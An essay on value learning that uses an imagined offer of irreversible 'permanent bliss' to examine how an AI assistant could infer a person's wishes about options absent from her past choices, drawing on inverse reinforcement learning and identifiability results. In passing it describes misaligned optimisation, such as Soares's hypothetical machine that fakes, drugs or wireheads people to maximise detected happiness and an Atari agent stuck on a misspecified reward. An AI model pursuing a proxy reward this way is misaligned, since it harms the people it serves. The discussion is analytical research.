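# Extrapolating Learned Human Preferences to Unprecedented Options: The Case of Safe Permanent Bliss

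## Permanent bliss as a choice for machines that learn what people want

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems, called value learners, that infer what people want from what they do and say, and then act on it. Most of the options these systems deal with will be familiar to people, such as meals, routes, jobs and medical treatments. Permanent bliss is an imagined pleasure that is intense, harmless and unfading, and that lasts for the rest of a person's life once it begins. No one has ever accepted or refused it, so it is a clean test of what a value learner should conclude about options that its evidence doesn't cover.

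Suppose an AI assistant has booked Ruth's travel, done her shopping and kept her diary for fifteen years, and has learned her preferences from thousands of choices. She pays extra for a window seat. She gave up wine eight years ago. Every Sunday she visits her mother, who no longer recognises her, and she comes home sad. Then a new procedure becomes available, and the assistant could arrange it for her. It takes one painless hour, would not harm her health, and would make her feel intense pleasure for the rest of her life. It is also irreversible. The assistant can predict her choice of seat almost every time, but that doesn't show it can predict whether she would want the procedure. Her Sunday visits suggest that she does not live for pleasure alone, but she would behave the same way if she went out of guilt and longed to be rid of it.

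### The offer and its relatives

The offer of permanent bliss has four terms. The pleasure is intense, well above what a good day brings. It is safe, causing no illness, injury or early death, including death by self-neglect. It is unfading, so neither tolerance nor boredom reduces it. It is irreversible, so no later choice by Ruth or anyone else can restore her earlier state. The terms don't specify whether she would still read, work or visit her mother. Anyone who hears the offer has to make an assumption about this, and people who assume different things are answering different questions.

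Every pleasure people have known fails at least one of the four conditions. The pleasure of a good meal fades before the meal is over. Falling in love can be intense, but the intensity fades, and hardly anyone would call it safe. David Pearce, a British philosopher who has campaigned since the 1990s to abolish suffering through biotechnology, discusses stronger candidates in his 1999 essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*. He reports that rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin keep taking it but still eat and sleep. With unlimited cocaine, they do almost nothing else, lose up to 40 per cent of their body weight and die within a month. In ordinary life, he says, feedback mechanisms in the nervous system stop well-being from lasting long.

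The closest precedent for permanent bliss is electrical stimulation of the brain. In the 1950s James Olds and his colleagues let rats press a lever that sent a small current into their own brains. Such experiments gave rise to the word "wireheading", which here means producing pleasure in a person by acting directly on the brain. Pearce's essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* gives rates of up to 10,000 presses an hour and claims that this stimulation, alone among pleasures, never grows dull. The rats also neglected themselves to death, and it is doubtful how much pleasure they felt. A revised edition (Pearce, 2026) attributes the frenzy to wanting (the drive to obtain something) rather than liking (the pleasure felt on having it). If that is right, undiminished lever-pressing is evidence that the drive does not fade, and the older claim about pleasure loses most of its support.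 An electrode can also be switched off, so even a perfect one would not be irreversible.

The offer of permanent bliss is easy to confuse with several similar ideas, and evidence about them only partly applies to it. A drug high, for example, wears off and carries risks. Someone who has refused drugs all her life may have been avoiding dependence or arrest, and a safe, lawful and lasting pleasure carries neither risk.

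Pearce himself proposes raising people's mood while letting ordinary life continue. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of a talk on his site HedWeb, he compares wireheading, designer drugs and genetic engineering as ways to end suffering, and prefers genetic engineering. He says each person's mood fluctuates around a partly heritable set-point. He would raise the set-point greatly and keep the fluctuation, so that a person would still have better and worse hours, all of them good by present standards. His examples are hyperthymic people, the small minority who are exceedingly happy nearly all the time and still respond to what happens around them. He argues that uniform bliss would destroy the brain's sensitivity to its surroundings, because a signal that never varies carries no information. He thinks lifelong wireheading would appeal only to "a handful of severe depressives",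 though he cites no survey, and he does not rule out uniform bliss in a far future where machines do everything unpleasant.

His second reason concerns identity. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, considers converting a person's matter into "utilitronium", which produces only intense, undifferentiated pleasure. He says that, intuitively, the result would not be him, whereas a higher set-point would preserve most of his values, memories and preferences. Although he offers this as an intuition, the difference between the two proposals matters for predicting what people would accept.

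The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives people any experience they desire while they float in a tank. Its users believe they are writing novels or making friends when they are doing neither. Philosophers and psychologists have asked many people whether they would use it, and a person might refuse because she dislikes being deceived. The permanent bliss offer involves no false belief, so that refusal would be weak evidence about Ruth and the procedure.

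A reversible trial, such as a week of bliss followed by a return to normal and a conversation, would produce evidence that the permanent offer cannot. That evidence would still be about only a week, and many people who would happily try a week in a monastery would not take vows when they arrived.

### What a value learner learns from

Most value learners are built around a reward function, a rule that gives an outcome a higher number the more the person wants it. The system estimates this rule from training data, here the choices, comparisons and statements that people have supplied, and then looks for actions whose outcomes score well.

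The question of whether to choose permanent bliss arises for systems meant to do better for people than they do for themselves. It would never arise for a system that merely imitated Ruth, because nobody in its data ever chose permanent bliss. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim as learning from human behaviour a function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system can use it to exceed human performance. That includes reaching outcomes that no human has reached.

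Here, "reward" means how much a person wants an outcome, which need not match how pleasant the outcome is. If the two were the same, permanent bliss would win by construction and there would be no puzzle. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people's values would be fairly easy to predict if they valued things exactly in proportion to pleasure and pain. But people also seem to value free speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool. Equating reward with happiness is also dangerous, because an agent rewarded for human happiness could alter human minds until they were happy with anything, a concern that LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* attributes to the researcher Daniel Dewey.

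Three kinds of evidence do most of the work. A demonstration is a person doing the thing herself, as when Ruth drives to her mother's. A comparison is a pick between two options put side by side. A statement is what she says she wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a system can treat all of these as the same sort of event, a choice from a set of options by someone who usually, though not always, takes the one she wants more. In the simplest case, where the options are themselves outcomes, the probability that she picks option *c* from the set *C* is

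$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here *r* is the reward function and β measures how reliably Ruth chooses the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the option with the higher reward. To infer *r* from her choices, the system starts with many candidate reward functions and shifts its belief towards those under which her choices were likely. If she takes the window over the aisle in 88 of 100 bookings, and β is 1, the window scores about 2 points more than the aisle.

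The system knows the set *C* when it learns from comparisons, but when it learns from demonstrations it has to guess what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, an assistant that counted permanent bliss among the things Ruth could have done on those Sundays would treat nearly eight hundred visits to her mother as refusals of bliss.

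Statements need a further step, because a sentence has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues use the instruction "Do not go over the water". The system works out which courses of action fit the words and treats the speaker as having chosen those over the ones that fit other words. This is manageable for an instruction about water, but harder for a remark about how to live. Suppose Ruth once said, after a film about sedated patients, that she never wanted to end up like that. It is much less clear which lives she was ruling out, and whether a blissful one was among them.

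Much current work turns other behaviour into comparisons. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the moments when a person steps in to correct a robot. It treats the corrected behaviour as better than the behaviour it replaced, and uses the timing of the intervention to derive further comparisons among the robot's earlier actions. Corrections provide a lot of information about preferences when mistakes can be fixed. But a correction cannot undo an irreversible procedure, and a person in permanent bliss might never make one.

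The formula also shows how Pearce's proposal differs from permanent bliss. Adding the same amount *k* to the reward of every option multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(β*k*), which cancels. So if a higher set-point raised the reward of everything in Ruth's life equally, she would go on booking window seats, and fifteen years of data would still help predict her choices. Pearce's example is a listener who prefers Mozart to Beethoven and keeps that ranking while enjoying both far more. But the data would not show whether Ruth wants a higher set-point, since she has never chosen between a life with one and an ordinary life, and nobody has shown that a real intervention would raise everything evenly. Under permanent bliss, if every activity feels equally good, differences in pleasure can no longer guide her, and her old choices may be a poor guide to her new ones.

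### An early statement of the problem

Worries about machines and pleasure centres predate today's systems. Soares (2015) gave an early full statement of the difficulty in *The Value Learning Problem*, with a hypothetical superintelligent machine in mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley released the paper as the last of six reports on its research agenda.

Soares considered Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a system to recognise positive human emotion from faces, voices and posture, then build a machine that acts to produce as much of it as possible. He objected that the machine would do best by manufacturing huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. If it is required to use real humans, it may drug them, and if drugs are forbidden, it may turn to manipulating the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Each ban rules out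 one method, but the goal has not changed, so the machine looks for the nearest method still allowed. Soares argued that learning the goal from examples instead of writing it by hand does not remove the danger, since a training set can cover every dimension its makers thought of and still miss one that matters. He wanted the system to notice such gaps and ask its operators about them.

Soares assumed that people would consider the manipulated brains a bad outcome, which is easy to conclude in his story because nobody asks the people concerned. The permanent bliss offer lacks most of the features that make that judgment easy, since the pleasure is real, it does no harm, and the assistant could ask Ruth before acting. His argument doesn't address the remaining question of whether people want it.

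### Revealed and stated preference

Economists call a preference "revealed" if it is inferred from an actual choice and "stated" if a person reports it in answer to a question. Demonstrations supply revealed preferences, statements supply stated ones, and comparisons can supply either. Ruth reveals a preference when she picks between two dishes and eats the one she picked, but she only states one when she picks between descriptions of two lives she will never lead.

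Actual choices are useful evidence of what people want because they have consequences for the chooser. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, notes that economists can treat a preference as a black box, a function from situations to decisions, and build useful models without knowing the reasons behind it. He also gives cases where this approach misleads. In one test, children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they will receive the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five and so get the two. Judged by this choice alone, they prefer fewer treats. An addict who takes a drug while wishing he did not want it poses the same problem, in a case much closer to permanent bliss.

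There are no revealed preferences about permanent bliss yet. The first would appear when someone accepted it, and that person could not choose again. Stated preferences are available now, but the speaker risks nothing by answering. Pearce opens his essay with one from the Dalai Lama, who spoke to neuroscientists in November 2005. If a riskless electrode could free him of negative emotions without impairing his intelligence and critical mind, he said, "I would be the first patient." This does not amount to accepting permanent bliss, because he was asking for freedom from bad feelings, which is less than intense pleasure, and he made a sharp mind a condition, which the permanent bliss offer does not promise.

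Ruth's assistant therefore has to decide what to infer about her and permanent bliss, from data that contain nothing like it, and what to do before it knows. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Suppose the assistant concludes that there is a 70 per cent chance she would want the procedure. That is enough to book her a seat on a flight, where a mistake would matter little. But if it wrongly says yes to bliss, the mistake will last the rest of her life, and the woman she becomes will probably not complain. If it wrongly says no, it can correct that later, but Ruth is fifty-eight, and if she would have wanted bliss, she cannot get back the years spent waiting.

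## Why past choices leave the value of permanent bliss open

Even after observing fifteen years of Ruth's choices, her assistant may still be unsure whether she would want the procedure. Further observation would help only if her new choices differed from the old ones in ways that bear on this question, and such choices are hard to find.

### Three readings of one record

A toy example makes the difficulty plain. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Give every life two scores from 0 to 10, one for pleasure (*p*) and one for engagement with the world (*e*), which covers doing things, knowing people and caring about what happens to them. The value of a life to the person who lives it is a weighted sum:

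$$V(p, e) = w_p\, p + w_e\, e, \qquad w_p + w_e = 1$$

Now suppose that pleasure and engagement went together in everything Ruth ever chose between, so that *p* equals *e* for every option on record. A good holiday scored (8, 8) and a dull one (4, 4). The value of any such option is simply *p*, because the weights multiply the same number and add up to 1. Every pair of weights therefore predicts the same behaviour. Three pairs can stand for the whole range:

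| Hypothesis | Weights (*w_p*, *w_e*) | Present life (6, 6) | Permanent bliss (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: only pleasure counts | (1, 0) | 6 | 10 |
| H2: both count equally | (0.5, 0.5) | 6 | 5 |
| H3: only engagement counts | (0, 1) | 6 | 0 |

Under H1 Ruth should have the procedure, under H2 declining is slightly better, and under H3 the procedure would ruin her life. The answer changes when *w_p* passes 0.6, and her record doesn't show whether her *w_p* is above or below that value.

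Bliss scores (10, 0) only if it ends her engagement altogether, which the terms of the offer don't specify. If she kept her 6 points of engagement, bliss would score (10, 6). It would then be worth 10, 8 or 6, depending on which of the three hypotheses is true, and she would lose nothing by accepting under any of them. The example uses the hard case, in which the blissful life contains only pleasure.

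More data of the same kind never separates the hypotheses. Take a choice between (6, 6) and (4, 4). By the choice formula that Jeon and colleagues use, with β at 1, Ruth picks the first about 88 per cent of the time on H1, H2 and H3 alike. When she picks it, the assistant multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the same 0.88 and rescales so that the three add up to 1, which returns them to their previous values. After a million holidays, the assistant will be very good at predicting her holiday choices, but if it started with a probability of one third for each hypothesis, it will still have one third for each.

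The assistant learns far more about the weights from a choice in which each option is better on one score. If Ruth chooses between a lazy week at (7, 3) and a busier one at (5, 5), she takes the lazy week with probability 88 per cent on H1, 50 per cent on H2 and 12 per cent on H3. If she takes it, the assistant's probabilities for the three hypotheses move from one third each to about 59, 33 and 8 per cent. A dozen such choices would make the assistant nearly certain of the weights.

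Real lives include such choices, so the assumption that *p* always equals *e* is too strict. Ruth's Sunday visits seem to be an example, since they bring little pleasure and a good deal of engagement. But the assistant doesn't observe these scores, and if Ruth visits out of guilt, visiting may be the more pleasant option, which fits H1.

Even if the assistant learned from many lazy and busy weeks that Ruth trades a point of engagement for a point of pleasure, all those weeks had engagement scores between 3 and 8. She might trade evenly across that range but refuse to give up more engagement for any amount of pleasure once engagement got close to zero. Using the weighted sum to score (10, 0) means assuming that she trades at the same rate all the way down to zero engagement, which none of those weeks could confirm.

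### The general result

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, and researchers in the field have understood since the 1990s that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data. They call a reward function "partially identifiable" when several candidates would fit even unlimited data equally well.

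The framework uses two functions. The first, *f*, maps a reward function to the data a person with that reward function would produce. The second, *g*, maps it to whatever the system needs to compute, such as the best action in some situation. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions that agree on *f* also agree on *g*. In the toy example, *f* gives Ruth's choices among holidays and *g* gives the verdict on the procedure, and H1 and H3 agree on *f* but not on *g*.

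A good deal of the ambiguity does no harm. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a person who usually, though not always, takes the better action. Assume that the observer knows exactly how often she takes each action *a* in each state *s*, which is more than any real observer knows. Pick any numbers whatever, *v*(*s*), for how good it is overall to be in each state. Then the reward function

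$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes her observed behaviour exactly right. Here π is how often she takes the action, *T* is the chance that it leads to the next state *s′*, γ is the discount on the future, and λ is how much randomness her choices contain. A count shows where the freedom comes from. With 100 states and 5 actions in each, the reward function has 500 entries. Her behaviour supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five frequencies in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 entries free, one for each state. Economists found the same thing earlier for their own models of people who decide in sequence: *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the proof to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

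This freedom doesn't matter while the world stays as it was, because what she already does is best under all these reward functions. Once her actions start to lead to new outcomes, the best choice can depend on which reward function is used. Cao and colleagues stress this point and borrow it from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that patterns in people's behaviour shift when policy changes their circumstances.

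Permanent bliss is a worse case because none of Ruth's actions could have led to it. Skalse and colleagues call a transition reachable if some possible course of events from an actual starting point includes it. They prove that neither demonstrations by people who choose with some randomness nor comparisons between whole courses of events constrain the reward of unreachable transitions. Fifteen years of bookings would look the same whether the value of bliss were 10, 0 or minus a million. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this sort of result beyond finite lists of states and finds that the reward is equally unconstrained wherever the observed behaviour never goes.

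By contrast, if Ruth reliably chooses what is best for her, we can put an upper limit on the reward of any option she could have taken but didn't, because she would have taken it if its reward were higher. Refusing permanent bliss would limit its reward in the same way, but she has never had that option.

The procedure would begin with Ruth walking into a clinic, which she has done before, but a theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests that this familiarity doesn't help. If an action leads somewhere different in a new environment, then for any expected reward, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The theorem assumes that reward depends on where an action leads as well as on the action itself, which seems right for walking into clinics.

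### Why a more varied record doesn't reach bliss

Cao and colleagues also prove that observing behavior under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, determines that function up to an added constant, which has no effect on choices. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a small example with two grids that share the same kinds of cell in different layouts. Teaching a system in one layout, even with unlimited feedback, leaves an ambiguity that can make it fail in the other, while teaching it in the second layout yields a reward that works in both. So a designer who wanted to know how Ruth weighs pleasure against engagement should look for situations where she has one without the other, such as a convalescence spent in great comfort and complete idleness.

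This is good advice for ordinary options, but the proof by Cao and colleagues assumes that the observer knows how the person behaves in every state. They point out that nobody can identify the reward of a state the person can't reach, since there is no information about how she acts there. Ruth's behavior during a comfortable convalescence doesn't provide this information about permanent bliss, because she knows the convalescence will end.

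*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a similar problem using a simulated mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" usually call for the same moves. The paper calls a maze "non-distinguishing" if every best way of reaching the corner is also a best way of reaching the cheese. These mazes correspond to the choices in which *p* equals *e*. The paper proves that if the other mazes are rare enough in training, an agent can score within any fixed tolerance of perfect and still head for the corner after the cheese has moved.

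Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training mazes, picking those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese then faces many mazes with the cheese somewhere else. In their grid-world experiments, this training failed less often than training on random mazes, though it still failed sometimes. It also requires the ability to train in the distinguishing mazes and a reliable signal there of what the designer wants. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that if every maze available beforehand is non-distinguishing, some other assumption is needed. With permanent bliss, the distinguishing case is the procedure itself, and the signal would have to come from someone who has already undergone it.

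De Font-Reaulx separates two problems. The first is underdetermination, where several sets of values could have produced the same behaviour. The second, the value generalization problem, would remain even if the system had interpreted every past action correctly, because people care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show an attitude towards. Statistics about other people can fill some of the gap. Spotify can predict whether a listener will like a band she has never heard, because many similar listeners have heard it. But nobody similar to Ruth has had permanent bliss, and de Font-Reaulx concludes that a statistical approach must fail for outcomes without any precedent. He proposes inferring unknown values from known ones instead.

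A system that must still give a verdict has to base it on something besides past choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they do this. Some methods pick any reward function that fits the choices, which may not be the true one, some plan for the worst of those that fit, and some take a weighted average. In the toy example, the average depends on the weights. With one third on each hypothesis, bliss is worth 5, so Ruth should keep her present life, which is worth 6. Weights of 50 per cent on H1, 30 per cent on H2 and 20 per cent on H3 are equally consistent with her past choices, but they make bliss worth 6.5, so she should have the procedure.

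Spreading the weight evenly isn't neutral either. Lazzati and Metelli show that the most popular "uninformative" choice, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some patterns of behaviour likelier than others before any data arrive. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* makes the similar point that when a learned reward is transferred to an environment with very different reachable states, it mostly reflects the learning algorithm's built-in biases. Observing more behaviour won't fix this, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the ambiguity will probably never be removed completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

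### What refusing drugs shows

Someone who refuses drugs may only be avoiding the risks, and even a small risk can be reason enough to refuse. So people turning down intense pleasures isn't clear evidence for H3.

Ruth, at fifty-eight, may have thirty years left, or about 11,000 days. Suppose a drug would raise her pleasure from 6 to 10 for one day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dependence that lowers the rest of her life to (3, 3). On H1, she gains 4 points for that day, but her expected loss is 33 points (3 points a day for 11,000 days, divided by 1,000). So she refuses the drug even if she cares only about pleasure. H2 and H3 also predict refusal, so the assistant can't learn from it which of the three is true.

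If the pleasure is permanent and carries no risk, the same calculation under H1 gives a gain of 4 points a day for 11,000 days. Price can also explain a refusal, as can brevity, since a pleasure that lasts an hour may not be worth a trip across town. Ruth may have given up wine to protect her liver, sleep better, save money or keep a clear head on Sundays. Only the last of these reasons suggests that she would mind how bliss affected her engagement.

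Acceptances are hardly more informative. Someone who accepts an evening's pleasure gives up very little else for it, and she may want it mainly for the company. Accepting it doesn't commit her to accepting a procedure for permanent bliss.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example of how means can be mistaken for ends. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables if her reason is taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if it is health. Permanent bliss is rather like ice cream with all the harm removed, and a long record of eating vegetables doesn't show whether Alice would want it.

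### Means that pass for ends

Marklund and colleagues then ask how much damage the confusion can do. They distinguish reward, how good a state is in itself, from value, which also counts what the state is likely to lead to. Sitting in a dentist's chair has low reward but high value. They worry that systems learn a mixture of the two and then treat all of it as reward.

Their model has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward *M* and then returns directly to the common state.

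Suppose *M* = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the terminal goal. It collects 20 − 1 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, which is the highest possible average. Now suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except on the stepping stone, where it is +1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, always moving on earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, but staying on the stepping stone forever earns 1 a step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible outcome.

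The general theorem holds even when the error is very small. Suppose the learned reward is a blend of true reward and value (up to a change of scale and an added constant). For any fixed share of value in the blend, however small, an agent that maximises the blend ends up on the stepping stone permanently if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

Marklund and colleagues also show how a system could learn such a blend. The usual method for learning from comparisons assumes that people judge each clip of behaviour by the reward within it. Suppose people also count what they expect to happen after the clip ends, as they do when they prefer a car because it will age better. In the simplest case, where each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method learns only value, given unlimited data. The agent then gets stuck in the three-state model once *M* is even slightly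 above 1. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture that includes some true reward.

These proofs cover one small model, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of blending is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. But they point to similar behavior in earlier experiments with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model rewarded it for being close to the key. They expect similar problems wherever the very good states are hard to revisit and some poor state that usually leads to them is easy to stay in.

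The paper doesn't discuss bliss, but the model applies quite directly if Ruth values success as a means to pleasure. She learns Italian, mends friendships and finishes projects for the pleasure they bring, which is soon over. Engagement is then the stepping stone to pleasure. A system that rewards engagement for its own sake has moved from H1 towards H3, and it will advise her against a procedure that would have given her everything she wanted. On H3 it would also give the top score to a life of joyless busyness, (0, 10).

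Ruth may instead value pleasure as a sign of success, because it usually means that the joke went down well or that the friend has forgiven her. The theorems don't strictly cover this case, because they concern stepping stones, which come before the thing they lead to, while a sign comes after the thing it indicates. But the system makes much the same mistake by rewarding something that mattered only because of its connection with something else. It shifts towards H1 and recommends the procedure. Ruth would then feel successful for the rest of her life without any of the successes, which is worth 0 on H3.

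So the same kind of error can make a system wrongly refuse bliss or wrongly recommend it, depending on what Ruth values for its own sake. Future systems may get better at telling means from ends, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that they will do so perfectly, and in their model even slightly confusing the two is enough to produce the worst result. Giving systems more information about what people want may not be enough either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under conditions they consider natural, specifying a fixed goal that a very capable system could safely pursue would take a prohibitive amount of information.

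## Ways to carry known preferences over to a new option

People often know at once whether they want something that nobody has offered them before. When the first phones with cameras appeared, Ruth wanted one, and an assistant that knew her other purchases could have predicted that. Such a prediction requires an assumption about how her attitude to a new thing depends on her attitudes to old ones. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such assumptions, and any of them would work for a phone. But applying each one to permanent bliss requires some fact about Ruth that her record doesn't contain.

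### Adding up attributes

The camera phone combined two things that Ruth already owned. Lancaster (1976), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, assumes that every good likewise combines several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that consumers' preferences are for the characteristics rather than the goods themselves. On that assumption, someone who knew what Ruth would pay for portability, pictures and calls could price a phone she had never seen.

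The economist Daniel McFadden gave this idea a famous test in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 1972, before the new electric railway called BART opened, his team surveyed commuters about how they got to work. From their choices among cars, car pools and buses, the team estimated how much each attribute of a journey mattered, and in 1975 it went back to see who was taking the train. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, gives the details of one such model. Each way of getting to work receives a score, which for public transport looks like this:

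$$V_i = -0.0284\,\frac{\text{cost}_i}{\text{wage}} - 0.0259\,\text{ride}_i - 0.0689\,\text{walk}_i + \dots + k_i$$

Times are in minutes, and dividing the cost by the wage turns it into minutes of work. By these numbers, a minute of walking puts commuters off about as much as 2.7 minutes of sitting on a bus. The constant *k* covers whatever the researchers didn't measure about that way of travelling, such as comfort or the fear of crime. The same exponential formula that value learners use today, with β set to 1, then turns the scores into probabilities. The team could compute BART's score before anyone had taken the train, because BART had a fare, a travel time and a distance from each commuter's door.

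McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, reports that the model predicted BART would have a 6.3 per cent share of journeys to work in a sample of 631 people, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The actual share was 6.2 per cent, while the official forecast had been 15 per cent. McFadden says his team was lucky to come so close, given the large standard error. In an article for Access Magazine, he adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

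Train's figures suggest that luck was not the only reason the forecast was so accurate. He first forecast three ways of using BART, in which commuters reached the station on foot, by bus or by car. The model predicted that 7.5 per cent of the sample would walk to BART, but only 0.6 per cent, or four people, did. It predicted a total BART share of about 12.3 per cent, and the actual share was 6.8 per cent. Train then removed the four walkers from the sample and the option of walking to BART from everyone's choices. After that, the model predicted 6.3 per cent and the actual share was 6.2 per cent. The Nobel lecture reports these last two figures, and its shares for cars, car pools and buses also match Train's. So the famous forecast seems to leave out walking to BART, the one form of BART travel that the model got badly wrong.

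Train also looked for the cause. He tried two models in which commuters first decide on public transport and then pick a form of it, but these still overpredicted public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original. He found no sign that commuters valued a minute on BART differently from a minute on a bus. The error seemed to come from the constant *k*. For people who walked to BART, he had used the constant for people who walked to a bus, but commuters' choices after 1973 showed that the constant for BART should have been clearly lower. He tentatively concluded that walking to BART had some feature that no earlier way of travelling had, and that poor data on walking times explained much of the remaining error. As he pointed out, nobody could estimate the value of such a feature from data collected before BART.

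A train is enough like a bus that borrowing the constant was at least reasonable. It is harder to choose a source for permanent bliss, since no pleasure Ruth has known meets the terms of the offer. Borrowing the constant for a long holiday would make the procedure look wonderful, while borrowing the one for heavy sedation would make it look like something she should stay well away from. Her travel bookings can't show which comparison is right.

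A model can predict how many people will choose a new option much better than it predicts which people will. McFadden's model predicted the number of BART riders almost perfectly, but it gave the 39 people who ended up taking BART an average probability of 29 per cent of doing so, and everyone else about 5 per cent. That's fine for a transport planner, who mostly needs the number. But an accurate forecast that 6 per cent of people would accept permanent bliss would leave Ruth's assistant unsure whether she was one of them.

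### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had a chance to show it by running from one. He is also highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. Scorpions are bad for health and bodily integrity, and he has good reason to think the cousin values both.

He proposes to solve the value generalization problem in the same way. Many of our values are means to other values. If a system knows some of what a person cares about and what she believes about cause and effect, it can work out much of the rest. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

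$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here *r*(*o*) is the intrinsic value of *o*, meaning what it is worth to the person apart from anything it leads to, and the *x*'s are other outcomes she cares about. The impact on *x* is the difference in expected value between the case where *o* happens and the case where it doesn't. With a little algebra, his simple version of it becomes

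$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big]\,\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

or how much *x* matters to her, multiplied by how much she thinks *o* changes its probability. De Font-Reaulx's example is a woman named Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that avoiding flu is worth 50 points to her and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The impact is 50 × 0.06, or 3 points. If the sore arm costs her 1 point, *r*(*o*) is −1 and the vaccination is worth 2 points. If she were immune already, the impact would be zero and she'd have no reason to go.

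The formula separates means from ends, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can confuse. A system that saw Miriam at the clinic might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, which is the kind of mistake Marklund and colleagues studied. De Font-Reaulx objects that a single utility number for each outcome can't represent that she values one thing because of another. Without that information, the system can't infer from the vaccination that she dislikes flu, or use that dislike to predict what she would think of a new antiviral drug.

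He argues that the method also works for catastrophes without precedent, and this seems right. Nobody has ever shown by their choices what they think of an asteroid that destroys most of the world's cities. But it would damage health, families, work and comfort all at once, so nearly every term in the sum is large and negative. The system doesn't need to know which of these things Ruth values for their own sake, and any value she places on the asteroid in itself makes no difference.

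Permanent bliss is much harder to evaluate this way. Some of the impacts are zero, because under the terms of the offer the procedure does not harm Ruth's health or shorten her life. The others depend on why she values things. Suppose she would stop visiting her mother, and a visit is worth 3 points to her. If she values the visit only because it eases her guilt, she loses nothing by staying at home, since in bliss she would feel no guilt. But she loses all 3 points if she values it because her mother's comfort matters to her in itself.

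The formula gives *x* the same value whether or not *o* happens. This is reasonable for a flu vaccination, but the procedure might directly supply what most of the *x*'s were for. De Font-Reaulx presents his version as simplified, and a fuller one could let the value of each outcome depend on the others. It would still depend on what Ruth values for its own sake, including how much she values pleasure itself. So *r*(*o*), which hardly mattered for the scorpion or the asteroid, now largely determines the answer, and the assistant didn't know it to begin with.

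The assistant could try asking Ruth "why?" until her reasons run out. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no reason for hating pain. If all of Ruth's reasons ended in pleasure and pain, permanent bliss would be an excellent offer. But de Font-Reaulx also says that the idea that pleasure and pain are our basic reward has turned out to be empirically implausible. That is some evidence against the hypothesis that only pleasure matters to her, but the case depends on how much pleasure matters to her compared with other things, which this evidence doesn't show.

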